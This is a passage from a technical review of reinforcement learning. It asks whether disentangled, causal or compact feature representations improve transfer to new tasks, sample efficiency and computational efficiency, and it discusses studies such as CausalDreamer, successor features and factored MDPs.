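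Their encoder also had the advantage of training on balanced data. An agent that learns features from its own experience may see objects and rooms in fixed combinations, and methods that make features independent then mix the factors, as they would mix altitude and temperature. Suppose two crews each built half of the corridors. One crew paints 90% of its walls red and puts 90% of its rewards on the left, and the other paints 90% blue and puts 90% on the right. Red then occurs with left, or blue with right, in 82% of corridors, and colour and arm share 0.32 bits of mutual information. A training penalty on mutual information would penalize even features that perfectly separate colour and arm. But among the corridors built by one crew, the two are independent. Their *conditional* mutual information given the crew is therefore zero, so a penalty on this quantity would not penalize the correct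 features.

Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) apply this idea in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. In simulated control tasks with correlated variables, their agents did better than others after the correlation changed. The group's earlier method, *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (TED), uses the order of observations to separate the factors. Agents trained with TED performed better with new values of both irrelevant variables, such as the background colour, and relevant ones, such as the position of a goal. *Disentangled World Models* (2025) learns disentangled features from videos with distracting variations and transfers them to an agent that then trains in a different environment, which also improved results.

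These gains are evidence that the methods work, but weaker evidence that disentanglement is the reason. The experiments compare complete agents, and the better agent may also have had more accurate information about the variables that matter.

### New rewards

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, only the reward's location changes, while appearance and dynamics stay the same. An agent sees an image of a maze that shows its own position but not the goal. After it learns to reach one goal, the researchers freeze its features and train a new network on them to learn the values for another goal. The maze has 173 possible goals, including the original one. The features count as transferable if the new network learns to reach a goal better than an agent that starts from scratch.

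Each image shows everything except the unchanging goal, so these tasks are fully observable. The features don't need to include information from earlier images, so the results may not carry over to agents that must build features from a history.

Wang and colleagues trained 150 sets of features, using different auxiliary tasks and three kinds of output layer. The compact version had 32 features and used ReLU, a standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Another version used ReLU with 640 features. The wide, sparse version also had 640 features but used FTA, a function that sorts each of 32 numbers into one of 20 bins and has one feature per bin. For example, a value of 0.5 falls into the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, so the feature for that bin is 1 and almost all the other 19 are 0.

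The compact features transferred very well to the most similar goals, even better than the sparse ones. For dissimilar goals, they were worse than starting from scratch. Almost all the sparse features beat learning from scratch, with little difference between similar and dissimilar goals. The number of features alone does not explain this advantage, because 640 ReLU features also failed on dissimilar goals. None of the features helped when the new network could only compute weighted sums of them, so reusability depends partly on the network that uses the features.

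The researchers then measured six properties of each set of features:

| Property | Meaning | In the features that transferred best |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | the value changes little for a given distance between features | high |
| Dynamics awareness | successive states have more similar features than random pairs | medium to high |
| Diversity | states with similar values still have different features | medium to high |
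| Orthogonality | the lists of features for different states are at right angles | medium |
| Sparsity | most features are zero in any given state | medium |
| Non-interference | learning about one state does little harm elsewhere | did not stand out |

To measure complexity reduction, one averages the ratio

|V(φᵢ) − V(φⱼ)| / ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖

over many pairs of states, where φᵢ is the list of features for state i and V is the learned value. If two states have values of 0.9 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.2 when their features are 2 apart, and 4 when they are 0.1 apart. A low average means that the features have already done most of the work and the value network can be simple. The score is 1 minus this average, divided by the largest average in the study.

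These properties don't fully explain why the sparse features did better. Every sparse set had higher complexity reduction and diversity than every ReLU set, which makes the effect of these properties hard to separate from other effects of FTA. ReLU sets with higher complexity reduction and diversity tended to transfer better. Among the sparse sets, however, the three that transferred best were at the low end for complexity reduction, diversity and sparsity.

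None of the six properties measures disentanglement or how well the features capture the true state. But one auxiliary task tests the state criterion fairly directly, because it trains the features to predict the agent's coordinates. The best auxiliary task for the compact ReLU features was instead learning the values of five additional goals, and the best for FTA was predicting the features of future states. Wang and colleagues gave position prediction a very small weight in training, so it may have changed the features only slightly. They saw no obvious pattern among the auxiliary tasks, except that reconstructing the image and predicting the reward were generally not useful.

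The raw images provide a stronger test because they show the agent's position exactly. Yet a network that learned values directly from the images was not competitive with the learned features. Capturing the state is therefore not enough for reuse, even when the new task depends only on the state.

*Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties* (Wang, 2020), an earlier thesis on the same subject, supports the same conclusion. It transferred agents to two new goals in a simpler maze. For the more difficult goal, features trained with auxiliary tasks did better than features trained without them. These tasks included predicting the agent's position, which made the position easier for a linear probe to recover, and reconstructing the image, which made it harder.

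Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis on three Atari games, each with several modes that differ in speed, objects or rules. They trained an agent on the default mode, froze its features and trained new value networks on other modes. The features generally transferred, even from light traffic to fast, heavy traffic in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. Complexity reduction was high again, but dynamics awareness was only low to medium, and in two of the games it was lower than for an untrained network. Dynamics awareness was associated with transfer in the maze, but it may not matter in other environments.

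### New layouts and new environments

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) tested one method under several kinds of change. The researchers started from a large world model that had learned to predict video, actions and rewards in 200 tasks. An agent can plan by comparing the rewards such a model predicts for different sequences of actions. The model compresses each image into features that don't distinguish what the agent controls from what it doesn't. The researchers' method re-encodes these features into the same four blocks as IFactor, based on whether the contents are controllable and whether they are relevant to reward. During re-encoding, only the controllable blocks receive the action, and a reward predictor uses only the reward-relevant blocks. They then trained the world model further to predict the new features.

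This extra training alone might have improved the model, so Jha and colleagues also trained a matched control, which received the same amount of further training on the same data but kept the original features. In the table, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 1.

| Test tasks | Original model | Matched control | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks from training | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |
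| Two with a new background | 0.088 | not tested | 0.246 |
| One with a new object | 0.005 | not tested | 0.222 |
| Three with a new maze layout | 0.432 | not tested | 0.377 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | not tested | −0.055 |

On the familiar tasks, CausalDreamer beat the control by 0.032 on average and did better on seven of the ten. This is weak evidence that the four blocks help, because the average lead is about the size of its standard error and the control played only half as many episodes per task.

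The gains with new backgrounds and a new object are much larger. These tasks have no matched control, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the blocks and how much from the extra training. On the task of turning a rotating object with a robotic finger, for instance, the control scored 0.108 even with the original background, compared with 0.067 for the original model.

A separate analysis supports the idea that the blocks separate backgrounds from what matters. Jha and colleagues rendered the same episodes with two different backgrounds and compared the features. In the two tasks they examined, 79% and 74% of the difference was in the blocks that are irrelevant to reward, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding half of the original features. The separation is incomplete, and the later stages don't enforce it, because every block can depend on the action when the model predicts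 the future, and the reward predictions used for planning draw on all four blocks. The researchers also did not test whether the controllable blocks contain the effects of the agent's actions.

New layouts change what the agent's actions do in particular places, and CausalDreamer did worse on them than the original model in all three tasks. In environments with new dynamics and rewards, neither model planned meaningfully better than chance. Dividing features by control and reward can help an agent ignore a new background, but the agent still has to learn where the new walls are or how an unfamiliar game works.

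### Larger versions of the same task

An agent may also have to apply what it has learned over longer distances. Suppose the corridor agent trained with ten cells now has to walk 100 cells to the junction. If it uses the four classes that combine the cue reading with whether it is at the junction, it can walk forward and turn as before and still earn 0.8. If it has learned a separate action for each cell number, it has no action for the eleventh cell. A neural network might extrapolate correctly from the first ten cells, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

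Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem for POMDPs with infinitely many states. Their main example resembles the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves on an infinite grid and observes only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal ("warm") or took it further away ("cold"). It starts at most three steps from the goal during training and further away in the tests.

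The true state includes the agent's position relative to the goal. Not counting the goal, there are 24 positions within three steps and 220 within ten, so an agent that learned the right action for each position within three steps would have experience with only 11% of the positions within ten. But the agent can find the goal almost as quickly as possible if it sorts its histories into eight classes that represent directions of movement, because these classes mean the same thing at any distance.

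Mustakim and Lehnert prove a bound on the reward that an agent loses when it applies what it learned from one set of starting points to another. The bound has two parts. One is the error that the agent makes because it treats different histories as the same, and the other is the error that arises because the classes behave differently, or occur with different frequencies, in the new task. Under further assumptions, for n classes, m actions and T steps of training, the loss is at most proportional to

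1/nᵐ + (1 − (n − 1)/(T + n − 1)) ε + (n − 1)/(T + n − 1) + B.

The first term is the loss from merging histories, which shrinks as the number of classes grows. The third is the loss from meeting classes the agent did not visit in training, which grows with the number of classes. ε is the agent's error about classes it did visit, and B stands for differences between the two tasks that no amount of training on the first can overcome.

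With four actions, 1,000 steps of training, and ε and B set to zero, the sum is 0.06 for two classes, 0.006 for five, and 0.50 for 1,000. Very few classes are too coarse to represent a good policy, while a large number includes many that the agent has learned nothing about. The exact figures mean little because the formula leaves out constant factors. The formula also assumes that the class frequencies in the two tasks are random, whereas in a real environment they depend on the layout and the policy. The sum is an upper bound, so a lower value doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

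In an experiment with the grid, Mustakim and Lehnert defined each class by the agent's last few actions and observations. They calculated the best actions for each class when the agent starts near the goal, and then started it further away. Remembering only the last one or two steps led to many more wrong moves than remembering the last four. The researchers chose this kind of class by hand, so the experiment does not show that an agent would learn suitable classes by itself.

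This is an argument for minimal features that applies to partially observable tasks. It is not a reason to prefer disentangled features, because one can number the eight classes in any order. It is also an argument against capturing as much of the true state as possible, at least when only the scale of the task changes. If the reward changed so that the agent had to return to its starting point, the eight classes would not be enough, because they don't record how far the agent has walked.

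## Do these criteria predict sample efficiency?

An agent that keeps a separate estimate for every situation needs experience of every situation, so features that distinguish fewer situations can save samples.

In the camera version of the corridor, an agent that treats every image as a new situation can never try an action twice in the same situation. If a decoder maps the images to the 160 true states, and the agent needs ten trials of each of the four actions in each state, it needs 6,400 steps, however many different images the camera can produce.

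The agent also has to learn the decoder. Du and colleagues include this cost in a bound for block processes, in which each observation can come from only one state. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the number of episodes their method needs to get within ε of the best possible reward is at most proportional to

M²K²H log|G| + MKH³/ε²,

leaving out some logarithmic factors. M is the largest number of states possible at any one time step, K the number of actions, H the length of an episode, and |G| the number of candidate functions among which the method looks for its decoder. The first term is the cost of finding the states and learning how to reach them, and the second is the cost of measuring their rewards. The number of possible observations does not appear.

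It matters indirectly, because more varied images require a larger set of candidates. Squaring the number of candidates only doubles the first term, but a neural network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 32 million settings, so the logarithm can reach 32 million bits. The guarantee is then too weak to be useful, although the method may need far fewer samples than the bound suggests. If outcomes are random, the number of samples needed to learn the decoder also grows with 1/μ³, where μ is the agent's best chance of reaching the hardest-to-reach state. If that chance is one in ten, the factor is 1,000.

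Du and colleagues tested their method on a "combination lock" with three states and four actions at each step. One state is a dead end. From each of the other two, two actions lead onwards and two lead to the dead end, and only an agent that always avoids it can get a reward. With 20 steps, random actions succeed about once in a million episodes. The method did exponentially better than Q-learning with random exploration, even though the Q-learning agent saw the true state directly and the other agent had to decode it. The decoding method did better because it learns a way to reach every state instead of relying on random actions to get there. An agent can therefore have perfect features for the true state and still waste almost all of its experience.

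### Smaller tables

Ignoring the wall colour would cut the 6,400 steps to 800. An agent can keep the colour and need even fewer steps if the dynamics split into small parts. Suppose it has separate features for cell, arm and colour, and knows that each changes independently of the others. It can then learn one table for each feature. The table for the next cell has 40 entries, one for each combination of present cell and action. The arm table has two entries and the colour table has eight. Every step provides a trial for all three tables, so about 400 steps are enough for ten trials of each entry, provided they include every colour and both arms. Keeping the colour for a later task adds only eight entries.

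The reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. If the next value of each of n yes-or-no variables depends on at most k of them, the agent has to learn n × 2ᵏ entries for each action instead of 2ⁿ. With 20 variables and k = 2, that is 80 entries instead of about a million.

This argument favors disentangled features in particular. If each feature mixed all 20 variables, its next value could depend on all 20, and the small tables would no longer suffice. However, the agent must know or discover which variables depend on which, and its learning algorithm must use this structure. A standard network that estimates values from all features at once may not use it.

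The saving applies to learning the transitions, but not necessarily to learning the reward. If 20 switches work independently, an agent can learn how to flip them within a few dozen tries. But if only one setting of all 20 gives a reward, the agent may have to try about a million settings to find it.

### Almost exact values are not enough

Features that represent values well don't guarantee sample-efficient learning, as Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* In their setting, the agent receives a list of d features for each state and action, and some weighted sum of these features gives the value of every action to within an error δ. The agent can still need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

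The proof uses a tree of left and right turns. With 20 turns there are 1,048,576 endpoints, and only one of them gives a reward, of 1. The construction of the features goes as follows:

1. Give every situation its own random list of d numbers, scaled to length 1. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles. With 6,000 numbers, one can choose the lists so that the products of matching numbers in any two of them add up to between −0.1 and 0.1.
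2. At each level of the tree, exactly one situation lies on the path to the reward and has a value of 1. All others have a value of 0. Use the list of the situation on the path as the weights for that level.
3. The weighted sum is then 1 for the situation on the path and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other.

So 6,000 features are enough to represent every value to within 0.1. But the lists are the same wherever the reward is, so they contain no information about its location. An unsuccessful episode rules out only one endpoint. Even if the agent knows the whole map of the tree beforehand, it has to try about 940,000 endpoints to find the reward with a probability of 0.9.

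An error of 0.1 matters so much because it limits what the agent can infer from its failures. If the features gave exact values, 6,000 well-chosen measurements would determine the 6,000 weights. With the error, the weights for any untried endpoint are consistent with all the zeros the agent has seen so far. The random lists are typical, since almost any choice of features in this construction makes the problem hard.

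The tree is equally hard with features that meet the other criteria. Its true state is the list of turns taken so far, which the agent sees completely. One feature per turn would capture this state and be perfectly disentangled, but the agent would still have to search the endpoints. This is consistent with the bound for block processes, which grows with the number of states, because the tree has about two million.

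Du, Kakade and colleagues prove two similar results for other kinds of features. A single feature, equal to 1 for left and −1 for right, can represent the best policy exactly if it has a suitable weight at each level, but the agent may need exponentially many samples to find the sign of every weight. This is true even when the best action is unique and clearly separated from the other in the features. Features that approximate every transition probability to within δ aren't enough either. This is a weak requirement when there are many possible next states. If 1,000 next states are equally likely, a model that gives each a probability of 0 is off by only 0.001 for each state. Efficient learning is possible when the total error over all next states is small.

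Other conditions also restore efficiency. In deterministic environments, features that give the optimal values exactly are enough, although in the tree this would take about as many features as there are endpoints. An agent can also learn efficiently if it can watch an expert whose policy the features represent, since a single successful episode shows the path through the tree. Starting some episodes in places that a good policy visits helps too, because the agent can then learn the last turn first and work back to the root. The expert and the starting points concern the agent's experience, not its features.

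### Features as inputs and as practice tasks

The tree is a worst case, but robots often face a similar problem, because random arm movements almost never stack one block on another. In *Representation Matters*, Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues (2020) compared features on three such simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking it on another, and pushing two cubes to given positions. They trained several encoders on recorded images and froze them before the agents began to learn.

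Features from three methods counted as disentangled. MONet divides an image into objects and encodes each one, Transporter tracks points on things that move, and a hand-written program finds the average position of each colour. The entangled features came from a β-VAE with a low β and from a random projection of the image. For comparison, some agents received about 100 numbers directly from the simulator, and others learned from raw pixels.

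Disentanglement made little difference when the features were the agent's inputs. Agents with features from MONet, Transporter or the entangled β-VAE often performed nearly as well as agents with simulator states, whether they used 16 features or the full set. Agents that learned from pixels did not perform well on any task in the available time.

The results changed when agents had only two features. The researchers could pick the two disentangled features that give the green cube's position, and agents using them learned to lift the cube fairly quickly. Agents using a β-VAE with two features failed, even though those features were enough to reconstruct the image. The disentangled features' advantage depends on someone knowing which features the task needs. Two disentangled features also aren't enough for stacking or pushing, which require the positions of two cubes.

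In these experiments, the agents also practised simpler tasks that the researchers had designed, such as reaching for the cube and grasping it. Wulfmeier and colleagues then replaced these with tasks generated from the features. The agent practised maximising and minimising the value of each feature, so two features gave four tasks and 16 gave 32. Every agent now received the simulator state as input, whichever features defined its tasks. Agents with tasks from MONet or Transporter features learned to move the cubes and then to solve the final task, while tasks from entangled features worked poorly.

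Using features as inputs differs from using them as rewards because a network can unmix its inputs but not its rewards. Let c be the position of a cube and p the position of the arm, each between 0 and 1. A policy that receives c + p and c − p can easily recover both positions. But an agent that practises maximising c + p can get half of the possible reward by moving its arm without touching the cube, whereas one that practises maximising c has to move the cube.

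The number of features also mattered only for practice. The agents learned more slowly with 32 tasks than with four, even though they used every step of experience to learn all the tasks. Missing information did less harm here than in the inputs, because learning to move one cube helps an agent learn to stack two.

However, the researchers classified the features by how each method works, and the learned features they counted as disentangled came from methods that look for objects or moving parts, which a β-VAE doesn't do. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from separating the factors and how much from focusing on objects.

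### From a few skills to many goals

*Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (Grimm, Higgins and colleagues, 2019) makes a cleaner comparison. A cumulant is any number that an agent adds up over time as it would a reward. The agent in this paper divides the range of each of k features into m bins and learns km policies, each of which brings one feature into one bin. For each policy, it also learns to predict how long every feature will spend in every bin, with later steps discounted. These predictions are called *successor features*.

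For a new task, the agent fits the reward as a weighted sum of the bins. Applying the same weights to the successor features gives the value of each of the agent's policies on that task. In each state, the agent then takes the action with the highest value under any of these policies.

Grimm and colleagues prove that this method reaches any goal that specifies a bin for each feature or leaves some features open. With k features and m bins per feature, there are (m + 1)ᵏ such goals, so 54 policies cover a million goals when there are six features and nine bins. The proof assumes that the agent can bring one feature into its bin without changing the others, which lets it set the features one at a time without undoing earlier ones. The same assumption reduces what the agent has to learn. While a policy changes one feature, the others don't change, so their successor features can be calculated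 with a formula, and the agent needs to learn only 486 of the 2,916 predictions from experience.

The theorem applies only when the order of the steps doesn't matter, which excludes tasks such as cooking a meal. It also guarantees only that the agent reaches the goal, not that it does so as fast as possible.

The experiments used a flat room with an agent, a circle and a square. The disentangled features were the six true coordinates, and the entangled ones were rotations of them. Policies for the true coordinates gave a much larger head start on new tasks than policies for the rotated ones. Since a rotation loses no information, differences in informativeness can't explain this result, though they might explain the results of most of the experiments on transfer. The true coordinates had this advantage even though the proof's assumption did not hold exactly, because the agent has to walk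 to an object before dragging it and so changes its own position too.

But all the goals specified regions using the same coordinates, such as "the square at the top left". Goals that required an object to be in a diagonal strip might have favoured rotated features. The experiment also doesn't show whether an agent could learn sufficiently disentangled features from images, because the researchers supplied the coordinates.

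The paper is unusual in working out when the preparation pays off. The agent needed about 10 million steps to learn its successor features and then about 50,000 for each new task. DQN, a standard algorithm, needed more than 500,000 steps per task to reach the same performance. If n is the number of tasks, the preparation saves samples when

10,000,000 + 50,000 n < 500,000 n,

which is true from 23 tasks onwards. For a single task, the agent with disentangled features needs about 20 times as many steps as DQN.

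### Speed on the original task

Among the agents that transferred what they knew about cans and hats to a pink room, those with the disentangled encoder also learned the original task faster than those with an entangled encoder or an ordinary autoencoder. This early advantage depended on how disentangled the features were and was clearest with the A3C algorithm. Standard agents that could adjust their features during the task eventually did better, and the agents with frozen disentangled features ended up about 20% below agents with adjustable ones. As with transfer, differences in informativeness may explain the early advantage.

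*Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations* (Gmelin, Bahl and colleagues, 2023) requires much less separation, dividing the features into only two blocks. Its method, SEAR, trains one block to reconstruct a mask, an image that marks which pixels belong to the robot, and the other to reconstruct the whole camera image. The agent learns these features at the same time as its policy.

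In 18 simulated environments with five kinds of robot, SEAR learned faster than the other methods or matched the best of them. When one agent learned 50 tasks together, SEAR matched the best method but was not faster. A standard agent given the mask as an additional input did worse than SEAR, so access to the mask does not fully explain the gains. Training a single undivided block to reconstruct the mask also worked less well than SEAR, which is evidence that the division itself helps. The division is incomplete, however, because the block that reconstructs the whole image also has to describe the robot.

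Pore, Muradore and Dall'Alba (2024), in *DEAR*, try to remove this overlap. Their method keeps the mask but no longer reconstructs the whole image, and it penalises the two blocks when their vectors are not orthogonal. They report that this improved sample efficiency by at least 25% on three control tasks with distracting backgrounds and by about 10% on two kitchen tasks.

An agent trained with only the penalty did no better than a standard agent. Training on the mask alone helped, and combining the two worked best, so most of the gain seems to come from information about where the robot is. The penalty also doesn't guarantee disentanglement. The blocks (a, 0) and (0, a) are at right angles for every value of a, but both contain the same information.

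Another way to improve sample efficiency is to make the features more predictable. Many agents learn a world model that combines a prediction from the previous features with information from the newest image. If the image shows almost everything, the model can rely on it and never learn to predict well. This is a problem for planning, because the agent then has to predict future steps without any images. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (Islam and Huber, 2026) therefore hides random parts of the images during training. The visible share changes at every step, ranging from almost nothing to almost everything, and the model reconstructs only the visible pixels. During tests, it receives the full image.

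They compared this with training on full images in four simulated control tasks, with five runs of each. Agents trained on partly hidden images learned faster and reached higher rewards on three tasks. There was no difference on the fourth, balancing a pole on a cart, perhaps because the pole sometimes leaves the picture anyway. Hiding about half of each image on average worked better than hiding most of it or very little. The size of the hidden patches made little difference.

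This fits the idea that features should predict their own future, but Islam and Huber did not examine the features, so we can't tell whether the features captured more of the true state or were more disentangled. The tasks were also almost fully observable, so the agents did not have to remember a cue for long, unlike in the corridor.

### Counting the samples that features cost

Learning curves usually begin when the agent starts on its task. If the features come from earlier experience, the curves leave that experience out.

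| Study | What the features cost | Does the comparison count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | about 30 million recorded steps | apparently not |
| Grimm and colleagues | nothing, as the researchers supplied them; 10 million steps for the policies that control them | the policies, yes |
| Cans and hats, and the related robot arm | separate images, 4 million of them for the arm | no |
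| Gmelin and colleagues | the agent's own experience and masks of the robot | the experience, but not the masks |
| Pore and colleagues | the agent's own experience and masks of the robot | the experience, but not the masks |
| Islam and Huber | the agent's own experience | yes |

The simulators provided the masks. With a real robot, a program would have to find the robot in each image, and Gmelin and colleagues trained one on about 100 hand-labelled images. Both methods also worked with inaccurate masks, so producing masks for a real robot may take little work.

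The omitted steps matter less when all the encoders being compared trained on the same images, as with the cans and hats, because each agent had the same head start. In comparisons with an agent that learns from pixels, the omitted steps matter a great deal. At the 20 steps per second of the simulated arm used by Wulfmeier and colleagues, 30 million steps would take a real robot more than 17 days. The recordings also came from an agent that had already trained on the tasks with the help of simulator states. An agent that starts from nothing has no such recordings, and its early experience would contain few images of one cube on top of another.

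## Do these criteria predict computational efficiency?

An agent can learn from little experience and still need a lot of computing time, because it may do a lot of computation on each observation. It has to learn its features, update them at every step, and store them along with any model or table of values that uses them. If it plans, it also has to predict the consequences of many possible actions. Meeting a criterion can make one of these tasks less demanding without changing the others.

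### Twenty yes-or-no factors

Suppose the true state consists of 20 binary factors, which makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. A transition table for a single action has an entry for every pair of current and next states, or 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) entries. At four bytes per entry, the table takes up 4.4 terabytes.

Suppose that each factor's next value depends on the current values of only three factors, and that chance affects each factor separately. Three factors have eight combinations of values, so eight probabilities describe how one factor changes, and 20 × 8 = 160 describe how all of them change. Any entry of the large table is the product of 20 probabilities. Like the reduction in samples, this reduction in table size requires features that keep the factors apart, so disentangled features have an advantage here.

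The saving doesn't automatically extend to planning. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, crediting Koller and Parr, point out in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011, first published in 2003) that state values need not split up the way transitions do, even in trivial cases.

For example, let the 20 factors stand in a row. Each factor except the last stays 1 only if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 1, and the last never changes. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while the first factor is 1. A 0 anywhere in the row spreads one place to the left per step and eventually stops the rewards. With a discount of 0.9, the value is 10 if all the factors are 1, and 8.65 if only the last is 0. But if the tenth factor is 0, the last makes no difference. Its effect depends on all 19 others, so no sum of functions that each use only a few factors can give the exact value,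 although each transition involves at most two factors. (This value function happens to have another compact form, since it depends only on the position of the first 0. Many others don't.)

Guestrin and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation, a weighted sum of small functions. In their main example, an administrator maintains a network of computers, can restart one per step, and earns a reward for each working computer. A computer is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. The approximation can use one function per computer that indicates whether that computer is working.

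Finding good weights seems to require checking every state, but the method can deal with one factor at a time. Suppose the task is to find the largest value of

f(x₁, x₂) + f(x₂, x₃) + … + f(x₁₉, x₂₀).

For each value of x₁₉, the planner finds the better value of x₂₀ and records the result. It can then drop x₂₀ and do the same for x₁₉. This takes nineteen steps, with four combinations each, instead of a search through a million states. The amount of computation rises quickly when the functions share more factors.

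With this technique, Guestrin and colleagues planned for problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. If their planner converges to a policy, that policy's values fall short of the best by at most 2γβ / (1 − γ), where β is the largest error that the approximate values make in the Bellman equation for that policy. With γ = 0.9, this is 18β. The planner can calculate β afterwards, but there is no useful limit on it beforehand. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller, 2013; first presented in 2000) shows that, under some restrictions, the policy can also be represented compactly as an ordered list of if-then rules.

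### When the factors are hidden

These methods assume that the agent sees all the factors. If it doesn't, its belief over 20 binary factors may need 1,048,575 numbers, or about 4 megabytes, although 160 numbers still describe the transitions. *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) notes that the memory needed to store an exact belief and the computation needed to update it both grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 40 factors, the belief takes up 4.4 terabytes, while the transitions need 320 numbers. Storing a separate probability for each factor reduces the belief to 40 numbers but discards correlations between factors. When Boyen and Koller made approximations of this kind, updates became orders of magnitude faster, with little loss of accuracy.

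Planning is even harder. When the state is visible, planning takes time polynomial in the number of states, according to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011). *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a time proportional to K⁴ for a problem with at most K states, K actions and K steps, because the planner adds up the values of up to K next states for every step, state and action. With 20 factors, K is about a million, so planning takes a lot of computation even when the state is visible.

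When the state is hidden, the best action can depend on the entire history. With two actions and two observations, there are 4²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, which is again about 1.1 trillion. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, review what is known about the difficulty:

- Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems.
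- Coming within a fixed distance of the best reward is also PSPACE-hard.
- Under standard assumptions, some problems have no good policy that is short enough to write down.
- If the task never ends and rewards are discounted, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a given value.

A compact true state helps if it is small enough for the planner to cover the possible beliefs with a grid. If every probability has to be a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 beliefs over two states, 92,378 over ten and about 20 million over 20. The size of the grid depends on the number of states rather than the number of variables describing them, so a state described by a short list of variables can still be far too large.

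The planner can also skip beliefs that the agent never reaches. In the corridor, only 160 beliefs are possible after the first observation, one for each combination of cell, colour and cue reading. Planning is therefore easy, even though a grid over all beliefs about the corridor's 160 states would be far too large to enumerate.

Informative observations also make planning more efficient. Golowich and colleagues require that any two different beliefs predict observations that differ by at least a fixed proportion of the difference between the beliefs. Under this condition, old observations soon stop mattering, so the agent can plan with a short window of recent ones. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise meets the condition. The corridor fails it because the junction looks the same whichever arm holds the reward.

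Dobson and colleagues need only a decoder that guesses the true state from one observation and is right with probability at least ρ in every state. If ρ is 0.5, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is about one in a thousand. The planner can't identify the correct guesses, but it can keep a probability distribution over how long ago the latest one occurred and compute the belief from there. The corridor meets this weaker condition with ρ = 1/16, since a red wall away from the entrance and the junction is consistent with 16 states (eight cells, with the reward in either arm).

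The guarantees are mainly of theoretical interest because both algorithms take quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like K to the power of log K. For K = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ operations, and a ρ of 1/16 makes the exponent 16 times larger.

All these conditions concern what the observations reveal and which beliefs the agent can reach. Whether they hold would not depend on whether the features are disentangled or reversibly mixed.

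### Few features or few active features

The number of features is a poor guide to how much computation they require. For example, the 640 sparse features that transferred well in the maze experiments of Wang and colleagues come from sorting each of 32 numbers into 20 bins. The sorting involves no learned weights, so the 640 features take as many weights to compute as 32 ordinary features.

The next layer has 64 units. With 32 dense features it needs 32 × 64 = 2,048 multiplications, and with 640 dense features it needs 40,960. If only one bin in each group of 20 is active, a program that skips zeros needs only 2,048 multiplications for the 640 features. During learning, it also has to adjust only the weights of active features. The program must still store all 40,960 weights, however, and hardware that multiplies whole matrices at once may not benefit from the zeros.

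Reducing the number of dense features can save a lot of planning time. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compares two world models on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. One model describes each image with 196 patches of 384 numbers each. The other, C-JEPA, uses six vectors of 128 numbers each for objects, the action and the robot's own sensor readings, which is about 1% as many numbers. Planning 50 episodes on the same GPU took 5,763 seconds with the patch model and 673 seconds with C-JEPA.

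The patch model succeeded 91.3% of the time and C-JEPA 88.7%. Small size alone did not produce C-JEPA's result, since the original predictor's success rate fell to 60.7% when it was given the object features. Another type of predictor raised the rate to 76%, and training the model to infer whole hidden objects from the others raised it to 88.7%.

C-JEPA's features are disentangled at most in the loose sense that each object has its own block, and Nam and colleagues do not claim to identify causes. They also did not test a 768-number representation that mixes the objects together. The experiment is good evidence that compact features reduce the computation needed for planning, but it can't show how much of that reduction depends on keeping objects separate.

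### What it costs to learn the features

Träuble and colleagues, who tested transfer with a robot finger, used about 0.62 GPU-years for their 240 encoders and 86.8 CPU-years to train and evaluate 11,520 policies. That is about 23 GPU-hours per encoder and 66 CPU-hours per policy. GPU-hours and CPU-hours aren't directly comparable, but each encoder was reused for at least 40 policies, so its GPU time was spread across them.

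These totals don't show whether disentangled features save computation, because all the encoders produced ten features and every policy for a given task trained for the same number of steps.

CausalDreamer sorts features into four blocks by control and reward. Jha and colleagues spent 72 GPU-hours learning the blocks and 140 fine-tuning the world model to predict them. Fine-tuning a control model that kept the original features took 143 GPU-hours, so using the causal features increased the compute for this training by 48%.

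The new features are unlikely to make up for that extra computation during planning. They contain the same number of values as the old ones, and both models use the same planner, which tries 256 action sequences of 32 steps in each of four rounds, or 32,768 predicted steps per plan. A planner could save computation by leaving out the two blocks that are irrelevant to reward, but CausalDreamer predicts all four blocks.

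Many studies of disentangled or causal features don't compare computing time. *DARLA*, Grimm and colleagues, and the studies of SEAR and DEAR, for instance, compare methods by rewards and steps of experience. SEAR and DEAR also require extra training on masks of the robot, so their agents may need more computation even when they need fewer steps.

An agent doesn't have to pay for fine features before it needs them. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proves that the error in an agent's values is at most

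(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

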